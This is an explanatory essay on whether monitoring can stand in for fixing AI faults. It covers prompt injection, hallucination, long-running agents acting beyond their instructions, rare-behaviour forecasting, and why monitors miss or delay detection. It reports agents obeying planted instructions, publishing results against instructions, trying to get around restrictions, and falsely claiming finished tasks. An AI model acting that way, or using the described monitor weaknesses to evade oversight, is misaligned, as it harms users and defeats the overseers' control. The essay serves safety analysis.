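# Can monitoring substitute for fixing a known but unpredictable hazard in AI systems?

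## Which AI faults are known but can be neither removed nor predicted?

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) connected to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, that let it carry out tasks. A well-documented weakness of agents is that they may obey instructions a stranger has hidden in the web pages and messages they read. Fortune (2025) described how an attacker could hide commands in a page as invisible text to make an agent pass on its user's emails or drain a bank account. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test of the company's own browser agent in which an automated attacker placed an email containing instructions in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it read the email, followed the instructions, and sent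 the user's chief executive a letter of resignation.

OpenAI retrained the agent against such attacks and kept it in service, but said that prompt injection, the usual name for this weakness, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Other operators of AI systems also face faults that they can describe but cannot remove, and they cannot predict when those faults will next occur. They want to keep running their systems, and the usual proposal is to monitor them closely. Whether monitoring can justify continued operation is a question about evidence and arithmetic as much as about AI, and answering it requires defining a few terms.

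A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, whether or not harm has occurred. In the email case, it is an agent that acts on a person's accounts while reading text from strangers. A *known fault* is a failure mode that people have identified and described but cannot predict case by case, such as obeying hidden instructions. A *fix* would remove the fault or make it so rare that nobody needs to watch for it specifically. *Containment* leaves the fault in place and limits what the agent can reach or change. For example, an agent without permission to send mail cannot resign on anyone's behalf. A *monitor* is a person, a program or another AI model that watches the agent and raises an alert at signs of failure, such as a letter to the chief executive in a session that should have produced an out-of-office reply. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe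 enough for a stated use.

Safety engineers made these distinctions long before language models existed. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, use the example of fire. A designer first tries to eliminate the hazard by removing fuel and sources of ignition. If that fails, the designer adds a fire suppression system, which creates a new hazard because it can fail too. The same is true of a monitor. Bloomfield and Rushby still favour trusting "guards" around an AI component, because they think nobody can understand the component well enough to vouch for it directly. But their guards ultimately rely on simple, conventionally engineered parts, and a monitor that has to judge whether an email is appropriate would be hard to build that way.

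Four different claims travel under the heading of monitoring:

- *Monitoring as the only protection.* Detection and response are the main defence against the known fault, for as long as the system runs.
- *Monitoring as a bridge.* Detection and response are the main defence until a fix arrives.
- *Monitoring as one layer.* It works alongside containment, training and cautious design, and no single layer has to hold.
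- *Monitoring as a way to learn.* Watching a system in use turns up failures that tests missed, and developers use them to build a fix.

Whether monitoring can *substitute* for a fix depends on the only-protection claim and the bridge claim. A safety plan that relies on either is a monitoring-only plan. Few people dispute that monitoring is useful as one layer of protection or as a source of lessons, but it is a mistake to use evidence for those modest claims to support the two stronger ones. For example, when a company catches a failure in a limited trial and then retrains the model, this shows that people can learn from monitoring, but not that the company could have skipped the retraining.

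### Prompt injection

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C explained the mechanism by comparing it with an older problem, SQL injection. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types SQL into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database can never treat the text as a command.

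A language model does not separate instructions from data. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a stranger's web page all reach it as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model only predicts the next token. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system instructed to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model treats that text as an instruction when it should be data. Developers can train the model to give priority to genuine instructions, mark untrusted passages or try to detect attacks. David C argues that these methods all try to impose a distinction on a technology that inherently lacks it, and that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection.

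Developers should first know that the fault exists. They should then design the system so that non-AI code limits what the model can do, and make attacks harder where they can. Monitoring comes last. Logs should be good enough to reveal an attack in preparation, and failed tool calls may be an early sign because an attacker usually has to refine the attack. If a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that it may not be a good use for a language model, rather than recommending more monitoring.

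The underlying problem was still open in June 2026, when *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) described separating instructions from data as a major research direction. The survey finds that delimiters and role labels are useful but create no hard security boundary. It says a mature solution would let a model read untrusted text for information without letting that text change the model's goals or permissions.

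The measured success rates of attacks have fallen fast, however. VentureBeat reported that the system card, or safety document, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) put successful hijackings of its browser agent at 31.5% of attempts without added safeguards and 0.5% with them. For Opus 5, released in July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successes in 129 browser scenarios. Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers given fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Schneier concludes that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but that defenders are getting much better at preventing it in specific cases.

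These figures are the best evidence against treating prompt injection as permanent, since a fix only has to make the fault too rare to need special monitoring. But most of the figures come from the developer's own document, and zero successes in 129 scenarios puts an upper limit on the success rate but doesn't show that it is zero. Attackers outside a test can also study the defence before choosing a method. When an earlier model had brought the rate down to about 1%, Anthropic wrote that this "still represents meaningful risk". The tenfold gap between two leading developers also means that the fault was still far from gone across the industry in the summer of 2026.

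### False statements

Language models also produce confident, plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations, even without an attacker. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, offer an explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), and part of it is a proof.

The proof concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate the distribution of a large body of text. Suppose, generously, that this text contains no errors. Divide all plausible statements into a set of valid ones, $\mathcal{V}$, and a set of errors, $\mathcal{E}$. Now imagine a quiz in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random, and the task is to tell which are valid. Any language model can take this quiz: count an item as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's rate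 of generating errors, err, and its rate of mistakes on the quiz, err$_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid"), obey

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta .$$

The factor of two can be derived by considering each kind of quiz mistake. The first is accepting a false item. Each such item makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the quiz, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so these items add at least twice as much to the model's error rate when it writes as they do on the quiz. The second is rejecting a valid item, which happens when a true statement lies below the threshold. A model that matches its training text must then also place about the same total probability below the threshold. Valid statements there can account for only a little of it, at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, and the rest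 falls on errors. This match is a weak form of calibration (agreement between predicted and actual frequencies), and $\delta$ measures how far the model departs from it. Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ is small after ordinary pretraining, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its training score.

A model will make errors wherever valid and invalid statements look alike. Models rarely misspell words because spelling has patterns, but birthdays have none, and for every correct date there are 364 wrong ones. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the hallucination rate that could be estimated in practice. The rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.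 The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the probability of events not yet seen from the share of events seen only once.

Later training should remove these errors, and Kalai and colleagues blame its failure to do so on how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that admits ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. They propose stating the penalty in the question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because a mistake loses nine points.

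In the peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) add an experiment on the trade-off involved in a remedy. They had each of four leading models from late 2025 answer 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain when it judged its two answers inconsistent. Every model made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers. When they instead announced a penalty of three or nine points for each error, all four models without the consistency check ended with negative totals, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher.

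The theorem applies only to models that stay calibrated to their training text, so none of this proves that hallucination is incurable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. In its plain-language summary of the paper, OpenAI says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Web search helps but doesn't solve the problem, because under the usual scoring a model still gains by guessing when the search finds nothing.

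The framework also has gaps. It counts a biography with one wrong date and an entirely invented biography as one error each, and it cannot handle a question whose meaning depends on context the model lacks. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the earlier work by Kalai and Vempala on which the theorem builds defines a "fact" as any statement that belongs to the distribution of documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it produced a true sentence that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors explicitly, but it must still assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Despite these limits, there is good evidence for a trade-off between making fewer false statements and answering more questions.

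### Unauthorised actions by long-running agents

In the newest of these faults, an agent working alone for hours or days pursues its user's goal by taking a step the user did not allow. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the most detailed description, based on limited internal use of one model. In one instance, the model published results on a public code site although its instructions were to post them only to Slack, a workplace chat service.

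Several things combine to produce the fault. Earlier models tended to stop and report back when they met an obstacle, but this one often kept trying, including by attempting to get around its restrictions. Models also became worse at retaining their instructions as a run grew longer. And most controls check one action at a time, so a long run can lead to an outcome nobody would have approved even when every step looks acceptable.

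The argument that this fault has no complete fix is less rigorous than for the other two, and no theorem supports it. A long-running agent is valuable because it persists, so a developer cannot simply train persistence away, and OpenAI holds that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Partial repairs do work. Training the model to remember its instructions made it follow them for longer, and when OpenAI replayed some of the problem situations with new safeguards, it judged all the misaligned actions that the safeguards missed to be of low severity. This evidence is as of July 2026 and comes only from OpenAI's account of its own system. OpenAI gave no failure rate, so this fault is much less well measured than prompt injection.

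### Three meanings of "no fix"

"There is no fix" can mean that no fix is possible, that no fix is known, or that a fix exists but costs too much. The argument for monitoring is different in each case.

If no fix is possible, monitoring cannot be a temporary measure. The operator has to defend it as permanent protection and accept the residual risk (the expected harm that remains with all safeguards in place) for as long as the system runs, or give up the use, as David C suggests for systems that cannot tolerate that risk. None of the three faults is clearly unfixable. Schneier asserts that prompt injection in general cannot be fixed, but David C says only that a cure may never come, and a model can avoid the errors in the theorem of Kalai and colleagues by abstaining.

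Prompt injection and unauthorised actions fit "no fix is known" better. The argument for monitoring as a temporary measure until a fix exists applies most naturally to these faults, but its weak point is how long the monitoring may have to last. In December 2025, OpenAI expected to be working on prompt injection for years. An operator who promises to monitor "until there is a fix", with no date and no condition for stopping, has in practice adopted monitoring as the only protection and should have to defend it as such.

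False statements persist mostly because fixing them has unacceptable drawbacks. A developer can reduce them by letting the model abstain more often, but the model then gives fewer correct answers and ranks lower on benchmarks. Similarly, an agent that never reads text from strangers cannot fall for prompt injection, but it can do little web browsing. In such cases, somebody has to show that monitoring has smaller drawbacks than the fix. That comparison deserves suspicion when the developer benefits from skipping the fix and the users bear the harm. It can also become outdated. If the figures for Opus 5 hold up outside the laboratory, and other developers can match them, an operator who still runs a much weaker agent behind a monitor will find it harder to claim that nothing better was available.

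### What "unpredictable" means

AI faults are unpredictable in the sense that developers can often estimate how frequently a system will fail, but nobody can predict when the next failure will happen. Similarly, an insurer can estimate how many houses in a city will burn next year, but not which ones.

Even the failure rate depends on the number of attempts. The Decoder reported that a single strong attack got past the defences of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, 4.7% of the time on the Gray Swan benchmark. The figure rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, those figures would have been about 38% and more than 99%. The lower observed figures suggest that the risk varies between situations, with attacks succeeding quickly in some and failing a hundred times in others. Safeguards do not remove the effect of repetition.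 VentureBeat, citing an Anthropic system card from February 2026, reported that attacks on an agent operating a graphical interface had a 57.1% success rate by the two-hundredth attempt with safeguards on, compared with 78.6% with them off.

The same problem grows with scale. A developer tests a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, then releases it to answer billions. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, a test of a thousand queries will almost certainly find none, but a million queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Longer testing doesn't solve this when the required failure rate is very low. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours by testing alone would take about 115,000 years.

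Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a partial way around this. A model asked the same harmful question many times will usually refuse, but may occasionally comply. They call the share of harmful responses the query's *elicitation probability*. It carries more information than a single pass or fail, because two queries that each produced nothing harmful in one try may have probabilities of one in ten thousand and one in a hundred. Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so Jones and colleagues set out to predict the highest value among $n$ queries.

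$Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar rare events, the researchers argue that $-\log Q(n)$ should follow a power law in $n$, which is a straight line on suitably scaled axes. They fit the line to the ten highest values in a small test and extend it to larger $n$. As an invented example, suppose the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of about 0.005% and the worst in a thousand about 0.7%. Then $-\log Q$ has halved, from 10 to 5, while the number of queries grew tenfold. If it halves with each further tenfold step, the worst query in ten thousand will have a probability of about 8%, and the worst in a hundred thousand about 29%. On this extrapolation, the thousand-query test would be a warning even though no query in it exceeded 1%.

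The main experiments used requests to 2024 Claude models for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the worst query among 90,000, made from a sample of 900, came within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Over the wider range of sample sizes and models, the share was 72%, and the average error was 1.7 on a base-ten logarithmic scale, or a factor of about fifty, so some forecasts missed by far more. The tail method gave too low a figure 34% of the time, an error that gives false comfort. A cruder method, which fits a bell-shaped curve to the whole sample, did so 72% of the time. The gap was much larger in forecasts of how often queries would cross a set danger threshold. There the tail method was off by a factor of six or seven on average and the cruder one by a factor of two thousand or more, so averages are evidently a poor guide to rare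 cases.

Jones and colleagues then tried the method on behaviour closer to that of a misbehaving agent. They had a Claude model write 100,000 sets of background instructions. They then forecast whether any would lead the same model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Their worst-case forecasts were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They concede that a model's multiple-choice answers might not match what it does when it acts freely.

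The method assumes that queries in deployment resemble those in the test and are only more numerous. This is often reasonable for false statements, since people keep asking similar questions. It fails for prompt injection, because attackers change their approach in response to the model. It can also fail for long-running agents, because each run can reach a situation that no test contained. Jones and colleagues also verified their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, because they could not afford to generate the billions of queries that a real deployment handles, so forecasts beyond that range are extrapolation.

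They suggest that an operator could apply the method to live traffic, using the highest elicitation probability seen so far to estimate how close a model is to producing some unwanted behaviour and how much longer it could run at low risk. Live data would reduce the problem of unrepresentative tests. The forecast could help an operator decide when to withdraw a model, but it covers a whole population of queries, so it can't warn the operator that a particular session is about to go wrong.

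## When does a warning do the work of a repair?

To protect a particular session, an operator needs that session to produce a *precursor*, an observable sign that comes before the harm, early enough to act on it. For the browser agent that resigned on its user's behalf, the precursor could have been a draft addressed to the chief executive. But a draft only helps if a monitor notices it and someone or something stops the agent before it sends the message. A warning can substitute for a repair when this whole sequence, from precursor to stop, prevents the harm about as often as the repair would.

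### The four links

The sequence is a chain of four probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it:

- $q$ is the probability that a failure shows a precursor.
- $d$ is the probability that the monitor catches the precursor. It can't exceed the monitor's *coverage*, the share of the system's activity that the monitor sees.
- $p$ is the probability that the response comes in time. The *lead time* runs from the first detectable precursor to the harm. The *response time* runs from the same moment to an effective stop, and includes detection, review and shutdown. The response comes in time if it is shorter than the lead time.
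- $e$ is the probability that a timely response prevents the harm.

If serious failures start at a rate $\lambda$, the rate of failures that still cause harm is

$$\lambda\,(1 - q\,d\,p\,e).$$

Monitoring matches a fix that removes 99% of failures only if the success rates of its four links multiply to 0.99. If the links are equally strong, each needs a success rate of about 0.9975, which allows one failure in 400 attempts. A strong link can't make up for a weak one, because the product is never larger than its smallest factor. Some failures in other industries had no precursor. If 10% of AI failures also have none, even a perfect monitor and a perfect response would not prevent that 10%.

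Suppose a company runs ten million agent sessions a month and one in a million starts a serious failure, so ten failures start each month. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Link | Probability | Failures lost at this link | Failures still stoppable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A precursor appears ($q$) | 0.90 | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| The monitor catches it ($d$) | 0.95 | 0.45 | 8.55 |
| The response is in time ($p$) | 0.60 | 3.42 | 5.13 |
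| The response works ($e$) | 0.98 | 0.10 | 5.03 |

About five failures a month still cause harm, so this monitoring prevents as much harm as a fix that removes half of all failures. Raising $p$ from 0.6 to 0.95 would reduce the five to 2.0, while improving the monitor by raising $d$ from 0.95 to 0.999 would only reduce it to 4.7. Doing both would leave 1.6, compared with 0.1 for a fix that removes 99% of failures.

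Operators also have to measure the links on the right cases. $p$ is the share of real failures caught by the monitor that get a timely response. Drills with obvious staged failures will probably overstate $p$, because reviewers need longer to judge subtle cases.

Engineers who work on natural hazards use a shorter version of the same chain. Sättele, Bründl and Straub (2015), in *Quantifying the effectiveness of early warning systems for natural hazards*, define a warning system's effectiveness as the share of the risk it removes. For a debris-flow alarm in the Illgraben, a Swiss river catchment, this share equals the probability of detecting the event times the probability that people comply with the warning. Sättele and colleagues start from a basic compliance rate of 0.95, taken from traffic studies, and reduce it for false alarms and, where relevant, for insufficient lead time. An alarm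 that detected every debris flow and never gave a false alarm would still remove only 95% of the risk.

Published scores for AI monitors usually cover only the first half of the chain. The most common is *recall*, the share of real failures that a monitor flags, regardless of when it flags them. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on coding-agent records marked with the step where the agent first went wrong. It measured what share of a monitor's detections came within three steps after that point. One monitor, a set of 847 pattern-matching rules, had a recall of 86%, but only 23% of its detections came within three steps, about what random timing would have produced. It therefore caught about 20% of all failures in that time (86% × 23%).

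Over three-quarters of that monitor's alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong, because the rules matched harmless code. An operator who halted the agent at such an alert would still have prevented the harm, but only by luck, and the same rules would also halt many harmless runs. Language models generated the records from patterns of real incidents, so the percentages may not hold for agents in use. Any operator can still do the same calculation, multiplying recall by the share of detections that came early enough.

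### Lead time and inspection intervals

Maintenance engineers schedule inspections so that a warning comes early enough for a repair. They start from the P-F interval (for "potential failure" and "functional failure"), which is the time between when a defect becomes detectable and when the part fails. It corresponds to the lead time. Suppose a bearing starts to vibrate eight weeks before it seizes. An engineer who checks it every twelve weeks may miss the vibration entirely, and one who checks every eight weeks may find it the day before the bearing seizes. Reliabilityweb's *RCM*, a guide to setting inspection intervals, gives the conventional rule of inspecting at half the P-F interval. Here that means every four weeks, which leaves at least four weeks for the repair.

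The inspection interval doesn't depend on how often the part fails, as Maintenance World points out in its explanation of the method. A bearing that seizes once in twenty years still needs a check every four weeks, because it vibrates for only eight weeks before it seizes. The same reasoning applies to an AI operator who argues that a weekly look at the logs is enough because serious failures are rare. The expected harm is lower when failures are rare, but the operator has no more time to respond to each one.

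The effect on $p$ is easy to calculate. Let $L$ be the lead time, $T$ the time between checks, and $S$ the time needed for review and shutdown. If a precursor is equally likely to appear at any moment between two checks, then, as long as $S$ is shorter than $L$,

$$p = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{L-S}{T}\right).$$

In the worked example, suppose the lead time is ten minutes, a program scans the logs every ten minutes, and review and shutdown take four minutes. Then $p$ is 6/10, the value in the table. Scanning every five minutes raises $p$ to 1, because even if a precursor appears just after a scan, the system is stopped within nine minutes. But if review and shutdown take eight minutes, scanning every five minutes gives a $p$ of only 0.4. The rule of scanning at intervals of half the lead time therefore works only when review and shutdown fit into the other half.

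Reliabilityweb lists four conditions for using the method. There must be a clear sign of potential failure, the P-F interval must be reasonably consistent, checks must be practical at intervals shorter than that, and the time left after a check must be long enough to be useful. Frequent checks are easy in software because a program can read an agent's actions as they happen. The first two conditions are harder for AI agents to meet. A vibration sensor can flag any reading above a threshold, but in the long agent runs that OpenAI described, there may be no single step that looks wrong.

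Lead times may also vary so much that their average is misleading. Suppose a response takes four minutes, and half of the failures give two minutes' warning while the other half give eighteen. The average warning is ten minutes, but the response comes too late half the time, even with continuous monitoring. An operator therefore needs to know the whole distribution of lead times, especially the short ones.

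Detection can also succeed but leave almost no time to act. *PaSBench-Video* (2026) tests AI models that watch video and warn of dangers. For most models, correctly timed warnings left a median of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to intervene. Only the most sensitive models, which also raised more false alarms, had medians above three seconds, probably because they warned so often that some warnings happened to come early.

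### False alarms and the people who review them

Suppose the monitor in the worked example wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions. With ten million sessions a month, it would produce about 10,000 false alerts and 8.55 true ones, so fewer than one alert in a thousand would be real. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to less than one in a million.

The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm without considering how rare the event is. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied the idea to programs that watch computer networks for break-ins. Its example is a small office with two intrusions a day among 100,000 recorded events. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a detector that caught every intrusion would still raise 100 false alarms a day. Only about 2% of its alarms would be real, "by which time no one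 will care less when the alarm goes off". Improving the detection rate hardly changes this percentage, because false alarms far outnumber real ones. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff to support his claim about their reaction. He relied on studies of operators in power stations and factories, which suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before it becomes this unreliable.

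False alarms also lengthen the response time, even when every reviewer stays attentive. The monitor in the example raises about 14 alerts an hour, day and night. A reviewer who averages four minutes per alert can handle 15 an hour, so one person on duty has little spare capacity when alerts cluster or reviews take longer than usual. In the simplest queueing model, which treats arrival times and review times as random, the average wait is the share of time the reviewer is busy (0.93) divided by the spare capacity (1.1 alerts an hour), or about 50 minutes. Only about one alert in six gets a decision within the ten-minute lead time, so $p$ falls to about 0.17 and 8.6 of the ten failures cause harm. A second reviewer on duty cuts the average wait to about one minute, but the company would then be paying for 1,440 hours of work a month, or nine full-time jobs, to confirm fewer than nine real failures.

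Reviewers also become less attentive over time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve each command that could change something. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Hyrax's account of Anthropic's own study reports that testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers were also approving individual commands, most of which are harmless, rather than investigating alerts from a monitor. But people who investigate alerts face much the same conditions when fewer than one alert in a thousand is real.

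If reviewers tire, sending them more cases can let more failures through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by a coding agent. The simulated reviewer judges perfectly up to a set capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to 20%. With a capacity of 50 cases, the reviewer missed 39% of the dangerous actions when every action was sent for review, and 22% of them got through when only the riskiest 72% of actions were sent. This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, and Turan presents it as a reason to run a study with people. If the curve is roughly right, an operator can't make up for a poor monitor by asking people to look at everything.

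The number of cases that people can review therefore determines how many false alarms an operator can handle, as *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues. It cites a research set-up in which reviewers could examine 2% of an agent's runs. In the worked example, that would be 200,000 sessions a month. Some monitors can't be adjusted to flag so few sessions that a small team could review them. If a monitor gives its highest score to 1% of harmless sessions, any threshold low enough to flag anything will flag at least that 1%.

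A tighter budget also lowers $d$. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, adjusted one detector to four review budgets. The detector caught 26% of the fraud when it could flag 1% of honest sessions, 44% at both 5% and 10%, and 69% at 20%. Recall therefore means little without the false-positive rate. The worked example assumes that a monitor catches 95% of precursors while flagging only 0.1% of harmless sessions, which is optimistic by comparison.

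Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but uses up lead time. Sättele and colleagues describe a slope at Preonzo, Switzerland, that was monitored by sensors and collapsed on 15 May 2012. One day before the collapse, ten of the twelve sensors in their analysis pointed to the right day. But on 6 May most of them had pointed to 7 May, which would have led to an unnecessary evacuation. There was time to wait at Preonzo because the warning signs lasted for days. AI monitors that try to predict misbehaviour before it happens would gain the most lead time, but *PreAct-Bench* (2026) found none accurate enough. No model it tested caught at least 75% of the bad cases while being right in at least 70% of its alerts. That test assumed 8% of cases were bad, a rate 80,000 times higher than in the worked example.

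The remaining way to save time is to let the monitor stop the agent without a reviewer. Natural-hazard engineers automate the response when the lead time is short. The Illgraben alarm, with five to fifteen minutes of lead time, switches on red lights and sirens automatically, whereas at Preonzo experts decided on the evacuation. In the worked example, automatic stops would interrupt 10,000 harmless sessions a month, or one in a thousand. Many users would accept that if they could restart the task. But stopping can also do damage. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. Stopping a software agent halfway through moving a database could leave the data in a worse state than before.

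### Why a second monitor may add little

How much a second monitor raises $d$ depends on how many of the first monitor's misses it catches. If each monitor misses 5% of precursors and their misses are independent, only 0.25% of precursors get past both, and $d$ rises from 0.95 to 0.9975. But if the second monitor misses 80% of the precursors that the first one misses, 4% get past both, and $d$ rises only to 0.96. In the worked example, that increase would reduce harmful failures from 4.97 to 4.92 a month. If both monitors miss exactly the same precursors, $d$ stays at 0.95.

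If a second monitor can also raise alerts, and it flags different harmless sessions from the first, false alerts roughly double, to 20,000 a month. The operator could instead require both monitors to agree. If their errors were fully independent, that would cut false alerts to about ten a month, but it would also lower $d$ to about 0.90. The benefit of a second monitor depends on how much its errors overlap with the first's, which the operator can't work out from their separate accuracy scores.

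Two AI monitors may well share blind spots, since developers often train models on similar text, and two monitors that read the same log will both miss whatever it omits. In robotics, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that duplicate components may depend on the same software, communication links, calibration or power supply. The hazard can also disable several sensors at once. At Preonzo, duplicate sensors helped give the automated part of the warning system an estimated reliability of 0.988. But the moving rock destroyed sensors as the collapse approached, and Sättele and colleagues estimated a 0.4 probability that a given sensor had failed one day beforehand. They also note that most of the offshore sensors failed before the 2011 Tohoku tsunami reached the Japanese mainland.

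Treating lost sensors as a warning is a partial remedy. In their model of the Preonzo decision, Sättele and colleagues assume that experts evacuate when too few sensors remain intact. An AI operator could similarly halt an agent whenever its logs stop arriving.

The other remedy is to choose a second monitor that works differently from the first. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. Language models asked to judge the agents' work were poor at catching these false claims. For the same amount of human review, simple classifiers based on word frequencies caught four to eight times as many as the best language model. This makes such a classifier a promising second monitor to use with a language model, although the higher count doesn't prove that the two miss different cases. To find out, an operator has to run both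 on the same failures and count the ones that neither catches.

### Full operation, restricted operation or shutdown

Even a weak chain may be good enough if the system is very useful and its failures are cheap. The decision rule is to compare the available options by the net value of each,

$$V = B - \lambda\,(1-q\,d\,p\,e)\,H - M,$$

where $B$ is the monthly benefit, $H$ is the average harm from a failure that isn't stopped, and $M$ is the cost of monitoring, including harmless work that false alarms interrupt. The middle term is the residual risk. $H$ has to include harm to everyone affected, because an operator who counts only its own losses will run the system too freely. Shutdown has a value of zero, or less if people depend on the service and would suffer without it.

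Suppose the ten million sessions are worth \$5 million a month and monitoring costs \$0.2 million. The company could also restrict the agent, for example by removing its ability to make payments. This containment would reduce the monthly benefit to \$4 million and the number of failures that start each month from ten to two. The four links and the cost of monitoring would stay the same.

| Harm per failure | Full operation | Restricted operation | Shutdown |
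|---|---|---|---|
| \$100,000 | **\$4.3 million** | \$3.7 million | 0 |
| \$1 million | −\$0.2 million | **\$2.8 million** | 0 |
| \$10 million | −\$44.9 million | −\$6.1 million | **0** |

Full operation is best when a failure costs less than about \$250,000. Restricted operation is best from there up to about \$3.8 million, and shutdown is best above that. With a 99% fix, full operation would still be worthwhile at \$10 million per failure, because only 0.1 failures a month would cause harm.

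Monitoring can be an excellent investment and still not justify continued operation. In full operation it prevents about five failures a month, so at \$1 million per failure it saves 25 times what it costs, but the company would still lose money by running the system in full. The decision to keep operating therefore depends on the failures that get through and on what the alternatives offer, not on how many failures the monitor has stopped.

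Restriction is especially attractive when a small part of the system's work causes most of the failures. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, a method for estimating the reliability of machine-learning components, warn that a single overall failure rate can hide differences between operating conditions. A camera-based system, for instance, is more likely to fail in heavy rain than in clear weather. If nine of the ten failures in the worked example came from the 100,000 sessions that involve payments, the failure rate would be 90 in a million for those sessions and about 0.1 in a million for the rest. Removing that 1% of sessions would remove 90% of the failures, which no plausible improvement to the monitor could match.

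Sättele and colleagues recommend the same kind of comparison between warning systems and structural defences, based on cost and risk reduction. They say warnings are commonly used against hazards too large for any affordable structure, and as temporary or flexible measures on a smaller scale. These uses roughly match the only-protection and bridge claims about AI. But engineers can estimate the price of a dam or barrier before they choose, whereas an AI operator can't estimate the price of repairing a fault with no known fix. The operator can compare only running the system, restricting it and stopping it.

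### When the inputs are unknown

Operators need values for $\lambda$ and $H$ to apply the decision rule, and those running new AI systems may have neither. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) examines early warnings of sudden shifts in systems such as the climate, and gives two conditions for acting sensibly on a warning. The decision-maker must know the possible actions, and must be able to estimate with some confidence the costs and benefits of acting and not acting. If either condition fails, even a skilful warning is not enough to decide what to do.

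An operator who knows only that a failure could cost from \$100,000 to \$10 million can find a row in the table above to support any of the three options. Collecting more data on the monitor wouldn't help, because the uncertainty is in $H$. An average is a poor summary when most failures cost little and a few are disastrous. If one failure in a thousand costs \$10 billion and the rest cost nothing, the average is \$10 million, but the operator could run the system for years without seeing a costly one. If the harm can't be reversed, it may have no meaningful price.

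An unknown $\lambda$ causes similar trouble. When $n$ independent trials produce no failures, the statistical "rule of three" gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about $3/n$. *Agentic Commerce Bench* applies this rule to a detector that raised no false alarms on 80 legitimate cases, and reports a false-alarm rate of at most 3.8% instead of zero. If a company tests its agent in 100,000 sessions and sees no serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as 30 in a million. That would mean 300 failures a month at full scale, of which about 149 would cause harm. At \$100,000 per harmful failure, the value of full operation could be anything from a gain of \$4.8 million to a loss of \$10.1 million a month. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need three million sessions without a failure, all under conditions that resemble later use.

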